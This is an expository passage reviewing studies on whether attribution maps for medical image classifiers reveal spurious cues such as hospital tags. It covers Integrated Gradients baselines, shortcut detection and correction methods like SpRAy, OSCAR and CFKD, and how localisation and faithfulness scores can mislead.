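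A second experiment changed the lightness of whole images, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles stored as separate hue, lightness and saturation channels. In the confounded version, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal photographs and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. The AUC of networks trained on the confounded version fell from 0.97 on confounded test images to 0.64 on balanced ones, which shows that they had learned to use lightness.

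For every method except Deconvolution, the lightness channel received more importance in lightened images and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network was trained. The confounded networks had learned that darkness indicates an animal just as much as lightness indicates a vehicle, so a map of what they had learned should mark the lightness channel as important in both kinds of image. Deconvolution, which does not multiply by the pixel value, did this, and only for the confounded networks. But it mostly reproduced the background in the lesion experiments, so this one good result is hardly a reason to prefer it.

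How a hospital encodes a radiograph could therefore change the attribution map, even if the film is the same. Software can store bone as either high or low numbers. A bright metal letter beside the shoulder would gain importance under one encoding and might lose it under the other.

### Depending on the weights is not enough

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend mainly on low-level properties of the test image and are largely independent of the network. The evidence that the maps depend mainly on the image is strong, at least for these methods and images, but "largely independent" overstates the result. Training explained up to 33% of the variation in RIW when they compared balanced networks with networks that had never seen a watermark. They also accept that they cannot completely dismiss the effects of learned associations and unfamiliar features.

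A map can depend on the learned weights and still fail to distinguish an informative cue from an uninformative one. For example, suppose a linear model scores each pixel by $|w_i x_i|$, and pixels have a brightness of 0.9 in the watermark and 0.5 elsewhere. If the weights are equally large everywhere, the model has learned nothing special about the watermark, but RIW is still 1.6. If training has made the weights on the watermark 20% larger, RIW is 1.9. The watermark is prominent in both maps, and the method would pass the randomisation test in both cases because randomising the weights would change the map.

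The balanced networks may also have learned to use the watermark, but as a suppressor, subtracting it from the parts of the animal it covers. A faithful map would then mark the watermark and violate the statistical association property. For networks trained without watermarks, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one, so the watermark affected their outputs, and a faithful map might have to mark it too. The AUC doesn't measure how much the watermark changed the output for any single photograph, so the experiment is better evidence of whether maps identify informative features than of whether they are faithful.

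Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the scores. In the randomised-weights test, the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores changed while their sizes stayed similar, so signed maps might have separated the three kinds of network better. Signed maps would not have solved the problem of suppressors, because the strip of air in the two-pixel example also has a weight with a consistent sign.

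The study did not test Grad-CAM, occlusion or LIME, and there are reasons to expect them to behave differently. Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by the activity of filters deep in the network instead of by pixel values, although a bright object could activate many filters. Occlusion gives a region no importance if covering it leaves the output unchanged, however bright the region is. But covering a white watermark with a grey square changes the image more than covering a grey wall does, so salience could still somewhat affect the map through the network's response.

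The photographs also differ from medical images in several ways, but the same problem could well affect both. Lesions on MRI often stand out against the surrounding tissue, as do cancer cells on some tissue slides. Clark and colleagues suspect that some successful maps in medicine marked them for that reason, but did not test this. They also call for benchmarks whose planted signals blend in with their surroundings. In mammography, researchers have added a control for how conspicuous each lesion is.

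### When the disease is dark

Inverting the encoding also changed the image that Integrated Gradients uses to represent "no information", because a baseline of zero is black in the usual encoding and white in the inverted one. In medical imaging, the choice of baseline can make the method miss the disease.

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can appear as a dark area on a chest X-ray. Suppose a linear model gives a pixel there a weight of −2, because darkness at that point suggests a pneumothorax. The pixel's brightness is 0.05, but it would be 0.35 in healthy lung. With a black baseline, the pixel's attribution is $(0.05 - 0) \times (-2) = -0.1$, which looks like weak evidence against the disease. A rib pixel with a brightness of 0.9 and a weight of −0.2 gets −0.18, so it appears more important. With healthy lung as the baseline, the dark pixel gets $(0.05 -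 0.35) \times (-2) = 0.6$, which is strong evidence for the disease.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a baseline based on this idea. The baseline should show what the patient's scan would look like without the disease, so it should be a plausible medical image, closely resemble the patient's own image, and give little evidence for the disease. The paper calls this requirement semantic missingness.

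No such image exists for a real patient, so they generate one in two ways. The first uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs the image from it. A program adjusts the code until the classifier labels the reconstructed image normal with 99% confidence. The second uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and then removes it step by step, steering towards a healthy image. The classifier does not guide this process.

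They tested both on three datasets: chest X-rays with pneumothorax, brain MRI with tumours, and manometry, which records pressure along the oesophagus during swallowing. In manometry, low or absent pressure can be the sign of disease. The table shows the share of each map's importance that fell outside the area marked as diseased, so lower values are better.

| Baseline for Integrated Gradients | Manometry | Chest films | Brain MRI |
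|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Average over 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Average over 50 healthy training images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Generated healthy image, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Generated healthy image, VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

A black baseline did much better than a white one on the brain images, where the tumours were mostly bright. White did slightly better on the chest films. Manometry does not fit the pattern, since black did slightly better even though low values can indicate disease.

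Generated healthy images did best overall, but the gain on chest films was small, and 85% of the importance still fell outside the pneumothorax. The poor quality of the generated images may be one reason. Geiger and colleagues used the classifier's internal features to measure how far different sets of images were from real healthy ones. For chest films, the distance was 414 for diseased images, 348 and 388 for the generated ones, and 21 for a second set of real healthy films, so most of the difference remained. On brain MRI, the VAE reduced the distance from 1,240 to 291.

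They also give a mathematical argument. If $b$ is any baseline and $b^*$ the perfect healthy version of the image, then under certain smoothness assumptions

$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x; b) - \mathrm{IG}(x; b^*) \rVert \le C\, \lVert b - b^* \rVert,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $b$. This limits how far a map can be from the ideal one, but a closer baseline could still produce a worse map. In a test with artificial tumours, where the original healthy scan served as the perfect baseline, the maps did get gradually worse as the baseline moved away from it.

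These results measure localisation, not faithfulness. Geiger and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring pixels and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. Maps restricted to the diseased area did not consistently produce the fastest fall. The researchers could not tell whether the classifier had used information elsewhere or the altered images had confused it, so they set this test aside.

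A healthy baseline could also hide a shortcut. Any pixel that the generator leaves unchanged scores exactly zero, as a black pixel does against a black baseline. If a network relies on a hospital tag, and the generator fills in the collapsed lung but leaves the tag alone, the map will show nothing at the tag. If the generator has learned that healthy films rarely have tags, it may remove the tag too, and the map can then mark it. Whether the map shows the shortcut therefore depends partly on the generator, a second network that may have learned from the same biased films.

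## Can a map reveal a spurious cue that nobody suspected?

A developer who suspects that a network uses hospital tags can make maps of tagged films, look at the corner where the tag appears, and paint the tag out to check. In the watermark experiment, the researchers also knew where the watermark was and measured the importance there. A developer checking for unknown cues has no particular place to look. The cue may be an object too ordinary to attract notice, a change in sharpness with no outline, or a mark that happens to be missing from the films under review.

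### A network that certainly uses the tag

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether a map can reveal an unsuspected cue by planting cues in three sets of images. They used 12,282 radiographs of children's hands to train networks to sort bone age into five stages, 5,778 knee radiographs to train networks to grade arthritis from 0 to 4, and a set of photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set, they gave one class a cue: a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand radiographs, the cue marked children who had not reached puberty.

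A network may ignore a planted cue, so they measured its use by editing images. If $j$ is the class that had the cue in training, the spurious score is

$$P\big(\text{prediction with the cue added} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without it} \neq j\big).$$

Suppose a network puts 100 untagged hand films in classes other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 90 of them into pre-puberty, the network's score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

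They then compared maps from the two kinds of network in three ways:

- The known-cue measure (K-SSD) compares the spurious network's map of a tagged film with an ideal map that marks only the tag. High similarity is good.
- The unknown-cue measure (CCM, for "cause for concern") compares the two networks' maps of the same untagged film. It represents a developer who never sees the cue. High similarity is bad, because the spurious network then looks normal.
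- The false-alarm measure (FAM) compares the two networks' maps of the same tagged film. High similarity is bad here too, because the normal network then looks as if it used the tag. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal network's map with the ideal tag-only map.

The similarity score was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are their results for the tag, with each cell giving hands / knees / dogs:

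| Method | Known cue | Normal network against tag-only map | Unknown cue | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.76 | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.59 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.73 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.77 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.68 |
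| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.73 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added, 50 in this case.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a map can confirm that a network uses a visible cue if the developer already suspects it. They advise making the map for an image that contains the cue and for the class that the cue predicts. But maps of normal networks also resembled the tag-only map. On the dog photographs, the difference between spurious and normal networks was at most 0.07, and for the gradient it was in the wrong direction. Because a normal network may also highlight the tag, a highlighted tag is a reason to edit the film.

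The results for unknown cues are harder to interpret. Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps for both networks, so nobody would have noticed the cue from its maps. The other three methods scored 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. Taken literally, these scores mean that the spurious networks' maps looked different even without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag.

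Their conclusion may still be right, but these numbers are not enough to establish it. Two normal networks trained from different random starting points can also produce different gradient maps, and the table doesn't include a comparison between two normal networks. A developer also has no normal network to compare against, so even a large difference would be of little use unless something in the map looked wrong.

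For the blurred background, known-cue scores were only 0.13 to 0.35, so the maps did poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for. An appendix table appears to make the same comparison for the hand films but gives 0.49 to 0.92, and the paper does not explain the difference. Blur is also hard to recognise on a heatmap, because a map that is red all over the background does not show whether the network responds to the objects there or to their blur.

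### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, that the model might rely on spurious signals.

Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. One alternative, TCAV, scores how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, for which somebody has supplied example images. The other lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings:

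| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

TCAV was the only explanation that led people to reject the spurious model, and it did so only when they had been given a warning. TCAV also requires somebody to name the concept. Adebayo and colleagues could not distinguish the spurious network from the normal one when they compared scores for only the ordinary clinical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints.

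People who received no warning gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 when they saw SmoothGrad maps and 4 when they saw only predictions, a difference the paper marks as statistically significant. Their rating of the normal model stayed at 4. The maps seem to have made some people hesitate, but a middling rating would not necessarily keep a faulty model out of use. The task also required no medical knowledge, so a radiologist reading chest films might notice more or less than these participants.

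### A better result on chest films

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained networks to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large American archive. They added one of three artefacts to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive X-rays: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part. They left the negative X-rays unchanged.

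The test films had the same artefact in the same proportion, so the networks' AUC rose as the artefact became more common, reaching nearly 1 at 100%. Judged on accuracy alone, the most confounded network would have looked like the best.

Sun and colleagues compared Attri-Net, a network designed to be interpretable, with five methods applied to a standard network: Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation. Gifsplanation generates altered versions of the film that change the network's diagnosis. Attri-Net generates a map for each disease and makes the diagnosis from that map with a simple logistic regression.

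They scored the maps in two ways. Let $C$ be the set of pixels that the artefact covers and $T$ the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in the map. Confounder sensitivity is the share of the artefact that the map marks:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|C|}$$

A random map would score about 0.1. The measure does not penalise highlights elsewhere, since the network may also be looking at the heart.

The other measure is the normalised cross-correlation between the maps of the same film with and without the artefact. It is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern. A lower value is better when the network relies on the artefact, because adding the artefact changes the diagnosis and should change the map too.

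For both measures, Sun and colleagues used at most 100 films per test, and only films on which adding or removing the artefact reversed the prediction. Some results at 100% are missing because no film met this condition. Sun and colleagues do not explain why, which is surprising because the network could separate the classes by the artefact alone.

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal of high sensitivity and low correlation. SHAP did extremely well on tags. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a tag is small enough to fit inside one of the patches SHAP hides. It did worse on the bright lines, probably because hiding one patch removes only a piece of a long thin line. In the example with lines, Attri-Net was the only method whose map a person could easily interpret.

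Attri-Net succeeded partly because its classifier receives only the map. Anything that affects the diagnosis must therefore be somewhere in the map, though a person might still fail to recognise it.

Guided Backpropagation highlighted the artefacts about equally whether or not the network had trained on them. Its maps had also kept much of the image's structure in the randomised-weights test. A tag has sharp edges, so a highlighted tag in these maps gives little information about what the network learned.

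### Why the two studies disagree

Guided Backpropagation is the only method tested in both studies, and it had the best known-cue scores in one and failed in the other. These results are compatible because the known-cue measure covers only networks that use the tag, so a method that marks every tag scores well. Sun and colleagues also tested networks trained without the artefact, which revealed this problem. Guided Backpropagation also had the highest false-alarm scores in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, which is consistent with this explanation.

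Of the other methods in the two studies, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients use gradients, whereas SHAP and LIME hide parts of the film. Choosing films on which the artefact reversed the prediction gives SHAP an advantage, because hiding the artefact on such a film is likely to change the output a lot. This can't fully explain SHAP's better results, since LIME also hides patches and did less well.

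The selection also makes the results for uncontaminated training harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues say that a good map should not mark the artefact if the network never saw it in training. But they scored only films on which the artefact reversed the prediction. The output for those films did depend on the artefact, perhaps because the prediction was already close to the decision threshold, so a faithful map might have to mark it.

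The most important difference is what each study assumed a developer would see. The unknown-cue measure used films without the cue, whereas Sun and colleagues used films that had the artefact and calculated their scores from its known position. They showed that some maps highlight a cue when it is present, but did not test whether anybody would notice the highlight and suspect a fault. They call tests with people the ultimate assessment and leave them to future work.

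### Information that people cannot see

Maps may contain evidence of a shortcut that people miss. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human reader with a second neural network, which takes a map and classifies the model behind it as spurious or normal.

The images were simple computer-generated shapes, and the cue was a small square, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole image. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the detector on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each.

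The idea comes from information theory. If the two kinds of model are equally common, the smallest average loss a detector can achieve, measured in bits, is

$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two collections of maps are. It is 0 if spurious and normal models produce the same range of maps and 1 if their maps never overlap. In practice the detectors were too imperfect to estimate this reliably, so the Explainer Divergence Score is simply the detector's accuracy, with 0.5 as chance.

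For Integrated Gradients, the accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 on one set of flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on a set of three-dimensional scenes. On the scenes, it stayed above 0.98 even when the image contained no cue and belonged to a class that had never had one. Cardozo and colleagues found no obvious sign in those maps that a person could use.

This is good evidence that learning a shortcut can change a network's maps in places that seem unrelated to the shortcut, but it does not yet give hospitals a way to find unknown shortcuts. The detector learned from 70 models known to rely on the cue it had to detect, and someone auditing one diagnostic model for an unsuspected cue has no such collection. The images were also far simpler than radiographs.

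Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier measures. They scored artificial maps, some perfect and some made of random noise. On the unknown-cue measure, the perfect maps scored 0.991 and the random ones 0.996, although only the perfect maps contained any information about the cue. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had found a similarity of almost zero between random images. The SSIM score evidently depends on how researchers scale the maps and calculate it, so a label such as "weak" may not mean the same thing in different studies.

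### Auditing a whole dataset

Some cues have a known cause but no obvious appearance. For example, a network can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot point to the features that reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method for testing whether a diagnostic network relies on such an attribute. OSCAR looks for a pattern across a whole dataset instead of relying on someone to interpret individual maps.

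1. Take the network under audit and train two others. One makes the same diagnosis but learns from data in which the attribute is balanced across diagnoses. The other predicts the attribute itself, for example sex.
2. Make an attribution map from each network for every test image.
3. Divide the images into the same set of regions, average the map's scores in each region, and rank the regions from most to least important.
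4. Take each region's median rank over all test images. Each network now has one list of ranks, called its profile.
5. Measure how closely the audited network's profile agrees with the sex predictor's, after allowing for what both share with the balanced network.
6. Make a map of the regions that contribute most to this agreement.

The fifth step uses a partial correlation. Write $r_{TS}$ for the correlation between the audited network and the sex predictor, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{SB}$ for their correlations with the balanced network. Then

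$$r_{TS\cdot B} = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}.$$

Suppose $r_{TS}$ is 0.8. If the correlations with the balanced network are 0.5 and 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.76, so most of the agreement remains. If they are 0.9 and 0.88, the partial correlation is only 0.04. In that case, all three networks rank the regions in much the same way, perhaps because they all rely on the lungs or because their maps all highlight bright structures. Controlling for the balanced network therefore gives some protection against the effects of salience.

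Achara and colleagues trained the audited networks to detect pleural effusion using 10,000 chest films from CheXpert. Of these, 4,975 showed women with an effusion, 4,975 showed men without one, 25 showed women without one, and 25 showed men with one. For Alzheimer's disease, they trained on 1,347 brain MRI scans with a similar link between sex and diagnosis and tested on 502 people. A third experiment classified hair colour in photographs of faces, with gender as the attribute.

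The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design on the chest films and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It was 0.89 on the MRI scans and 0.85 to 0.97 on the faces. As the researchers added more images that broke the link between attribute and label, the networks did better on their worst group of patients or faces, and the partial correlation fell towards zero on chest films and became negative on faces. This gradual change is the best evidence that OSCAR responds to how strongly the data encourage a shortcut.

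It also distinguished biased from balanced networks, which a common alternative could not do. In that alternative, researchers check whether they can predict sex from a network's internal features. For one design on chest X-rays, they could do so with an AUC of 0.92 for the most biased network and 0.91 for the balanced one, even though the balanced network did much better on its worst group. A network can therefore encode an attribute without relying on it much for the diagnosis.

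There is less evidence for the regions that OSCAR marks. When Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the marked regions in face images, one network's accuracy on its worst group rose from 21% to 75%. On chest X-rays, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% for one network and lowered it from 35% to 33% for the other. They suggest that signs of sex are spread over much of a chest X-ray, partly through the shadow of breast tissue. Two networks may also rank the same region highly for different reasons, so agreement between their profiles doesn't prove that they use the same feature.

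OSCAR's reported significance also needs some caution, because its permutation test shuffles the regions as though they were independent. For the chest films, blocks of 16 by 16 pixels give 196 regions, but the last layer of the network used for most of the Grad-CAM maps has only 49 cells. Neighbouring regions therefore often get nearly the same score, which can make the p-values too small but doesn't affect the size of the correlation.

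An audit like this requires the attribute's value for each patient, enough data to train two more networks, roughly aligned images, and an attribution method that reflects what the networks do. Somebody must also choose the attribute to test. OSCAR can locate where signs of sex may influence a diagnosis without anyone knowing what those signs look like, but it would not reveal that sex was the problem if nobody had thought to test for it.

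### Sorting the maps into groups

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) does not require anyone to name a cue. It groups images whose attribution maps are alike, on the assumption that each group reflects a different way of reaching a prediction. A person then looks through the groups for a suspicious one. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the maps of two images, one common measure of their similarity is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

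where $\sigma$ controls how quickly the similarity falls with the difference between the maps. In a well-known 2019 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy to uncover an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. So attribution maps can reveal an unsuspected cue, at least when it is a distinct object that recurs in the same place.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under conditions closer to those of a small medical study. Most of their training and validation sets contained 1,000 images in total, with only 10 in each group that broke the link between cue and label. The medical images were tissue slides from Camelyon17, where a colour cast from two hospitals predicted breast cancer metastases, and 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, where size predicted the stage of growth.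 The non-medical images were artificial squares and photographs of faces.

They obtained usable groups for five of nine dataset versions. With the squares, where the cue was background brightness, SpRAy labelled nearly every image correctly. It did much worse with more complex cues. In one set of faces, only 20% of the images it assigned to a rare group belonged there. When gender was the cue for blond hair, they could not obtain reliable groups.

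Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender usually drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also had to try many settings, including which network layer to take the maps from. They knew what the cue was while they searched, and they doubt that someone who didn't know would have found the same groups.

SpRAy found cues that Delzer and Bender had not planned. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar across part of the picture, which by chance appeared only in healthy tissue, and it grouped the faces by background colour. These look like the unsuspected cues that an audit should find, although they made the intended cues harder to find. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks' predictions depended on these unplanned cues.

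### Correcting a shortcut after finding it

Most correction methods need to know which training images contain the cue, so they can do less if it isn't found. Delzer and Bender compared five methods, using either the true labels for the cue or labels from SpRAy. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the four combinations of diagnosis and cue. In the "two rare groups" version of the tissue slides, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer images from the other. In the "one rare group" version, the healthy images came equally from both.

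| Method | What it does | Tissue, two rare groups | Tissue, one rare group | Follicles, true labels | Follicles, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.3 | 75.4 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 63.2 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 76.1 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with large errors | 72.6 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from the internal features | 72.1 | 81.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
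| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | 81.3 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 68.8 |
| CFKD | Adds altered images that a teacher has labelled | 78.7 | 75.4 | 83.9 | 83.9 |

Correction usually helped, but no method was always best. RR-ClArC made the follicle network less accurate when it used SpRAy's labels. For most datasets, the researchers chose settings using only two validation images from each rare group, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

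Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which Bender had helped develop, did best on six of the nine dataset versions. Its score is the same in both follicle columns because it uses no labels for the cue. CFKD alters each image until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If an altered slide still shows healthy tissue but the network now predicts cancer, CFKD adds the slide to the training data with the label "healthy".

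The teacher therefore only has to identify the tissue, not the cue. This makes CFKD a promising way to correct a shortcut that nobody suspected, but in these experiments the teacher was another network, trained on balanced data. A pathologist acting as the teacher would have to judge about 4,000 altered images for a dataset of 1,000, and some alterations might be hard to classify.

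## How can the score given to a map be misleading?

Researchers usually compare attribution maps by a score, which a confounder can distort just as it can distort a classifier. Cardozo and colleagues, for instance, found that one published measure scored perfect maps and random noise nearly the same.

Most scores measure either localisation or faithfulness. A localisation score compares the map with a mask of the lesion, without involving the network. It can rise because of anything that makes the lesion easier to hit, such as its size. A faithfulness score measures how much the network's output changes when the pixels that the map ranks highest are altered. Some of that change can come from anything that disturbs the network, such as a block of blank pixels.

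### What a map scores by chance

If a map is scored by the share of its total importance that falls inside the lesion, the score depends on the lesion's size. A uniform map assigns the same importance to every pixel in the breast, so it contains no information about the lesion. On a mammogram, it still scores 2% if the lesion covers 2% of the breast, and 10% if the lesion covers 10%. A score of 4% is therefore twice the chance level for the smaller lesion but less than half the chance level for the larger one.

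Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, corrects for this with a score called the energy lift. Let $E$ be the share of the map's importance inside the lesion and $\pi$ the lesion's share of the breast area. Leaving out a small smoothing term, the lift compares the importance per pixel inside the lesion with that outside it:

$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{E/\pi}{(1-E)/(1-\pi)}$$

A uniform map has $E = \pi$ and scores 0 for a lesion of any size. With 4% of the importance in a lesion that covers 2% of the breast,

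$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{0.04/0.02}{0.96/0.98} = \log_2 2.04 \approx 1.03 \text{ bits}.$$

Each bit of the score represents a factor of two, so a pixel in the lesion has about twice the importance of a pixel elsewhere. The smoothing term mixes 1% of a uniform map into every map, because otherwise a lesion with no importance would score minus infinity.

The energy lift gives a chance-level map a score of zero, but it does not make scores fully comparable between lesions of different sizes. With the smoothing, a perfect map scores 12.3 bits for a lesion covering 2% of the breast and 10.0 bits for one covering 10%. Grad-CAM's coarse grid, whose cells are about 6 mm wide in Jaheen's study, is also a bigger problem for small lesions. Jaheen therefore also adjusts for lesion area when comparing dense and non-dense breasts.

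The pointing game is a simpler score that counts a hit if the map's highest point lies on the lesion. Jaheen also accepts a peak within 5 mm of the lesion. In a breast that covers 180 cm² of the image, a peak placed at random would land on a round lesion 10 mm across 0.4% of the time, but the margin raises this to 1.7%. For a lesion 30 mm across, the chance with the margin is 7.0%.

*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, by Aksoy (2025), shows how much lesion size can affect a score that isn't corrected for chance. Aksoy scored seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions by the area under a curve of IoU at 19 cut-offs. Grad-CAM scored 0.05 on small lesions and 0.17 on large ones. A map that marked the whole image at every cut-off would score at most 0.06 on the small lesions and at least 0.13 on the large ones. Much of the difference in Grad-CAM's scores may therefore come from lesion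 size alone.

The cut-off also affects how methods rank. When Aksoy counted every pixel above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, LIME came fourth. At 0.7 it came first because the other methods' scores had fallen. LIME's own IoU was 0.157 at both cut-offs, presumably because its maps had only two values.

### A map of where the disease usually is

Disease also has typical locations, and a map can score well just by marking them. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested this on chest X-rays with pneumothorax or pneumonia. They averaged the experts' masks from the training and validation films into a single map and used it for every test patient. This map uses neither the test patient's film nor a classifier.

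The maps were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all cut-offs. Its chance level is the share of pixels inside the mask, which differs between the two diseases, so their scores are not directly comparable.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst attribution method, smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
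| Best attribution method, XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

A map can score 0.46 for pneumonia, which may sound respectable, without using the patient's image. Of the eight methods, only XRAI beat the average mask significantly. It builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions instead of single pixels. The networks in the last row had a large advantage because they learned from experts' masks. Arun and colleagues recommend such networks for locating disease, though these networks would not explain another network's diagnosis.

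XRAI's maps failed the randomised-weights test on both datasets, so its success did not show that the maps reflected what the classifier had learned. On the pneumonia films, SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients located the disease significantly better with random network weights than with trained ones.

The randomisation test also has an arbitrary threshold. Arun and colleagues counted a method as passing if randomising the model's weights changed its map, on average, at least as much as switching to a different X-ray did. Guided Backpropagation passed by this standard, although it had failed in the original experiments by Adebayo and colleagues.

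A faithful map can also get a low localisation score. Arun and colleagues mention a classifier that relies on a chest tube, most of which may lie outside the outlined pneumothorax.

### High overlap without much reliance

A map can score far above chance and still mark a region that barely affects the output. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied two networks that use ultrasound videos to estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They measured the chance level by scoring random maps the same way as the real ones. The transformer's maps overlapped the ventricle 3.55 times as much as random maps did, and the convolutional network's maps overlapped it 4.20 times as much.

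They then replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. As a control, they did the same to another region of equal size. Replacing the ventricle changed the convolutional network's estimate 6.0 times as much as the control did, but the transformer's only 2.0 times as much. By this measure, the convolutional network relied on the ventricle three times as much as the transformer did, though the overlap differed by 18%.

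For 62% of the transformer's videos, its estimate hardly changed when Han and Kim replaced either the ventricle or the area the map had marked outside it. In those videos, the map's overlap with the ventricle was still 3.39 times chance, almost the same as the average. The two networks' overlap scores are not strictly comparable, because Han and Kim used Grad-CAM for one network and a method designed for transformers for the other, but the result for the 62% doesn't depend on comparing them.

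Replacing a region can also mislead. An expert had outlined the ventricle in two frames of each video. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in only those two frames, the transformer's estimate changed no more than when they replaced the control region. The other 30 frames still showed the ventricle, but someone who stopped at this test would have concluded that the network did not use it.

### Deletion and insertion

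Most faithfulness scores also depend on replacing pixels. In a deletion test, a program removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the highest, and records the network's output at each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the most important pixels first, so the output should rise quickly. Write $x_{-t}$ for the image without its highest-ranked share $t$ of pixels, and $x_{+t}$ for an image containing only those pixels. The scores are

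$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 f(x_{-t})\,dt, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 f(x_{+t})\,dt.$$

Low deletion and high insertion scores count as good.

The program has to replace the pixels it removes. If it uses black or grey blocks, their sharp edges may lower the output just because they are unlike the images the network was trained on, as with the grey square in occlusion. Suppose a pneumonia score drops from 0.90 to 0.40 when the program blacks out the 5% of pixels the map ranks highest, and to 0.45 when it blacks out a random 5%. Only 0.05 of the first drop is due to the map's ranking.

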